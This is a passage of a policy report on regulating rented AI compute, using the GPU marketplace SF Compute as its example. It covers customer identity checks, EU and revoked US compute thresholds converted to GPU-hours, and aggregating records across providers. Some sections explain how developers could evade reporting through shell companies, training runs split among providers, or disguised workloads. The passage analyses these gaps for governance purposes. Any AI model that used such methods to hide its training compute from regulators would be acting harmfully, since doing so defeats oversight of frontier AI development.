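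Egan and Heim rely on billing records, which protects a customer's code and data, but the identity files are sensitive too. Under the Commerce proposal, they would include payment details and a log of every administrative login. The proposal includes limits on who may see the records and measures such as encryption. These reduce the damage from careless handling, but every provider would still hold records worth stealing.

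Strict American rules might also send customers abroad. Egan and Heim concede this, and want allied countries to adopt similar checks, with the threat of withholding chips as a last resort. The November 2026 rule uses much the same leverage, since overseas data centers need American chips. Offshore rental was already a business before any American identity rule could have driven customers abroad, and the case of Megaspeed shows why it worried Washington. The Singapore-based company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, and authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News.

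The checks may also fail to find the real customer. A customer can set up a shell company, or split purchases among several accounts and providers, as bank customers did with cash transactions when the US began requiring reports of those over $10,000. Egan and Heim propose government spot checks and information-sharing between providers. Providers could use cryptography to find customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim also hoped a new federal register of company owners would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so a provider can't rely on it to identify who owns a domestic shell company.

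Enforcement matters as much as the wording of a rule. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Compute providers could behave the same way, and a private sublease is harder to detect than a missing bank report. SF Compute's order book helps because it lets A find a buyer easily while B still has an account with the company. Checks that took a week would make the order book less attractive, since A's unused GPU time would lose value while B waited for approval, and a private deal could start the same day.

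## Compute thresholds and the tracking of rented training runs

An identity check establishes who is renting, but compute thresholds depend on how much computation went into one model. That is harder to find out because a customer can spread the computation over many rentals.

### The American reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing or intending to develop very powerful models had to describe their training plans and security measures, state who held each model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and report the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

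Until the department wrote its own definitions, the developers' duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster counted if it could do 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data center, a threshold that California's SB 1047 later used. That capacity is far larger than any SF Compute is known to have managed.

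The order also told the department to make compute providers report foreign customers' large training runs, which led to the proposed rule on identity checks. Under the order's interim definition, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on one of those giant single-site clusters. A provider wouldn't have had to report an equally large run spread over several smaller data centers, although the developer's own reporting duty applied regardless of where the run took place.

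In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports on plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The Bureau apparently never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and no comparable federal duty seems to have replaced it. California's SB 53, signed later that year, sets safety and transparency duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

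### The EU's thresholds

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will.

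In practice the notice should often come before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that large runs take planning and that developers allocate compute in advance. The Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate the total before the main run and to notify it then if the estimate is over 10²⁵. A developer with a lower estimate must track its actual use. This tracking matters more for a developer who buys compute a few days at a time when the price is good, since they may have no advance allocation to base an estimate on.

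The guidelines also contain a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission generally treats a model above it as general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The figure is only an indication, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. It has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

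The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect in late July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. The thresholds seem unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no edits to Article 51 or 52. The Commission can still adjust the 10²⁵ figure as technology improves.

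The Act puts these duties on the model's "provider", which means whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. It doesn't mean the company renting out the GPUs. The duties are the same whether the provider owns its chips, leases them for five years or rents them by the hour on SF Compute, and they stay with the provider even if it pays a contractor to do the training. SF Compute has no duty to notify the Commission about a customer's model, however large the training run.

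### The thresholds in GPU-hours

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from their hardware use, in the same way as the earlier conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the developer does the sum for each period and adds the results. The table applies this method to the three thresholds, again at 40% of peak speed, with October's H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour:

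| Threshold | H100-hours | H100s needed for 30 days | Time on 1,024 H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, EU general-purpose guideline | 70,000 | 98 | 3 days | $190,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, EU systemic risk | 7 million | 9,750 | 9½ months | $19 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, revoked US order | 70 million | 97,500 | nearly 8 years | $190 million |

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is well within reach of an SF Compute customer. The $100,000 grant from the earlier example would buy about half the compute needed. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with only a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. At the Commission's assumed 50% of peak speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A 1,024-GPU cluster would supply those hours in 15 days.

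Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP is harder, but possible in principle. SF Compute's supplier specification refers to a network design that scales toward 2,048 GPUs, with some allowance for larger sites. A customer using 2,048 H100s would need nearly five months to reach the threshold. The company's homepage advertises contracts for thousands of nodes, and about 1,220 nodes would be enough to reach it in a month. But SF Compute managed only several thousand GPUs in total in late 2025, so an order of that size would probably require a cluster built or reserved for the purpose. The customer would have to negotiate the order with staff, making it highly visible to the company.

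Nobody is going to reach 10²⁶ on this market by accident. Even the 2,048-GPU cluster would take almost four years.

### How fragmented rental could hide a run

Suppose a startup trains a model in stages and shops around for the best price each time. It rents 256 H100s for ten days from one company, 512 for five days from a second, and 1,024 for two days from a third:

8.6 × 10²² + 8.6 × 10²² + 6.9 × 10²² ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

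The startup knows that it has passed 10²³ FLOP and must comply with EU rules if it offers the model in the EU. None of the three rental companies knows this, because the startup's use of each one was below the threshold. The startup wasn't trying to hide anything, but someone who was could split a training run the same way, and a rule that relies on each company's separate total would miss it.

Short leases make rented training runs harder to track. An operator has probably checked the finances of a customer with a year-long contract and talked to its engineers, but a customer who rents for two days leaves behind only an account and an invoice. A report compiled at the end of the month would arrive long after the two-day job had finished.

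Resale adds an accounting problem. In the earlier example, where company A sells one week of its month to company B, A has bought 737,000 GPU-hours but used at most 565,000. A total based on purchases would overstate A's compute and count the resold week twice. SF Compute can avoid this error because it keeps a schedule of which nodes each customer holds at any time, but an operator can't avoid it if a customer subleases privately without the operator's knowledge.

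These are all problems of training in stages, with each stage on one cluster. Training on several sites at once is also improving. In 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, on GPUs contributed by many separate participants. It used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb for language models, six operations per parameter per token:

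6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is nearly five times the general-purpose guideline, but only a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. It is one of the largest such runs made public, and used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024. A few more eightfold increases would bring internet-wide training past 10²⁵. A rule based on the assumption that large models come from large clusters still mostly works at the frontier, but it already fails at 10²³.

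### Why a single fast cluster still wins

Training across several rented sites is still harder than training at one, because the connections between sites are much slower. SF Compute requires a supplier with 1,024 GPUs to have at least 200 gigabits per second of internet capacity. Divided among 128 nodes, that is about 1.6 gigabits per second each, compared with 3,200 for each node's interconnect inside the cluster. A site may have more than the minimum, but its internet capacity is still a tiny fraction of the bandwidth inside its cluster. A team can have the sites exchange results less often and compress what they send, but this takes engineering work and may make the training less efficient.

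If splitting a training run makes it less efficient, the team needs more GPU-hours to get the same model, and providers bill for all of them. Splitting spreads out the billing records but doesn't reduce the total GPU-hours. A developer who can afford $19 million of compute would normally rather have it in one place, and cluster owners also prefer large tenants.

### What SF Compute is in a position to see

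A marketplace can also bring together records that would otherwise be scattered. If ten companies rent out their clusters separately, each sales department knows only part of what a customer has used. If all ten sell short-term rentals through SF Compute's order book, one company has the orders, the accounts and the delivery schedule, which makes the customer's total easier to work out.

SF Compute also has unusual control over hardware it doesn't own. Suppliers must give it access to each server's management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or replace its operating system even when the server has crashed. They can't put their own virtualization layer on the machines, because SF Compute runs its own. They must also give it administrative control of the software that sets which machines can communicate over InfiniBand.

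SF Compute needs all this to provide support, wipe machines between customers and keep tenants apart. It also means that a customer who wants a hundred nodes joined into one cluster depends on SF Compute's settings to join them, so the company knows the size of the largest fast cluster it has given anyone, even if it knows nothing about the job.

SF Compute's terms allow it to monitor customers' use of the marketplace and their data to respond to a law or government request, check for violations of its terms, deal with fraud and security problems, or protect people's safety. It can also suspend a customer immediately if the law requires it. There is no public evidence of how much monitoring the company actually does. The terms also advise customers to encrypt their data, which would limit what the company could learn by reading their disks.

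### From an invoice to a training run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for using compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Under its proposal, providers would secure their infrastructure against theft and attack, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. The paper compares this to how airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

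How well SF Compute could do any of this depends on the kind of evidence it uses:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and order records | Who had which GPUs, and for how long | Whether the GPUs were busy, and with what |
| Hardware measurements, such as power use and network traffic | How hard the GPUs worked, and probably whether they were training a model or running one | Which model it was, and which other rentals contributed to it |
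| The customer's code and data | What the customer was training, and on what | Compute the customer bought elsewhere, unless the files record it |

Billing records are the least intrusive source of evidence and are good at ruling customers out. An H100 running at full theoretical speed, using the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use, would need about 1.4 million hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer who has rented fewer hours than that can't have crossed the threshold on those GPUs alone. Nearly every customer on a market of SF Compute's size would fall below that figure.

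For the few customers who remain, a bill for seven million H100-hours could be for one large training run, fifty small ones, or a year of running a chatbot. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to tell these apart using basic technical data they can already access. Training tends to keep many GPUs busy together, with regular bursts of traffic between them, whereas a chatbot's load varies with how many people are using it. SF Compute already reads network counters, temperatures and power limits when it tests a supplier's cluster, so it has at least some of the tools. Its specification describes those tests but no such monitoring during a customer's rental.

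Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from running a finished model wouldn't produce the compute total that EU law requires. A developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, even though this looks like running a finished model on the hardware. It need not count failed experiments whose only result was what its staff learned, which look exactly like training. The developer knows which hours belong in the total, but an outside observer would have to guess even with excellent measurements.

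Heim and colleagues write that determining more detailed facts, such as the type of training data or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects data even while processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem for workload classification. A method that recognizes ordinary training jobs may fail on a disguised one.

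Their proposal is aimed at much larger operators than SF Compute. They focus on frontier models and expect the rules to affect customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, a range that begins around the 10²⁵ threshold at October's prices. Most of SF Compute's customers would never come under such a scheme. That is a point in its favor, because monitoring a graduate student's two-day rental would reduce privacy and cost money while giving a government almost no information about frontier AI.

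### Adding up a customer's total across marketplaces

SF Compute's advantage as a central record keeper is limited to rentals in its own order book. Vast.ai and Prime Intellect also let customers rent GPUs from many owners, and the large cloud companies sell short rentals too. If the startup in the three-rental example used three marketplaces instead of three rental companies, each marketplace would have complete records of its own part, but still none could calculate the total.

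To get that sum, the marketplaces would have to report to a common body or at least compare records. They would first need to agree on how to recognize the same customer under different account names, including those of subsidiaries and shell companies. They would also need a common unit of compute, because newer chips do more work in an hour. And because one marketplace may list capacity that its seller rented from another, they would need a rule that counts each GPU-hour only for the customer who finally used it.

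Companies have little reason to set this up voluntarily. A customer list is valuable to a competitor, and regulators may object if rivals exchange information about who buys how much. A marketplace that reported its customers while others didn't would probably lose some customers. The cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim suggested could reduce the risk of revealing customer lists to competitors. It wouldn't cover marketplaces that stayed out or were in countries with no such rule, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

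Reporting could start well above ordinary use. If each marketplace reported only customers who had used more than, say, 100,000 H100-hours in three months, researchers with small grants would not be reported. Somebody assembling 10²⁵ FLOP within a year would have to divide the work among about 18 marketplaces to stay below the limit at each one. The limit would be useless for enforcing the 10²³ guideline, because a customer could exceed 10²³ FLOP without appearing in any report.

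A combined total would still cover a customer, while the legal thresholds apply to individual models. A company that trains ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each has used 10²⁵ in total without crossing any systemic-risk threshold. A regulator could therefore use the reports to decide whom to question, but would have to get each model's total from the developer. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand documentation from a model's developer, including the computing resources used in training. That power doesn't extend to the company that rented out the GPUs, so the Commission may have no independent figure to check the developer's answer against. In the US, SF Compute and its competitors hold the billing records, but since January 2025 developers have had no general federal duty to report a training total that could be compared with those records.
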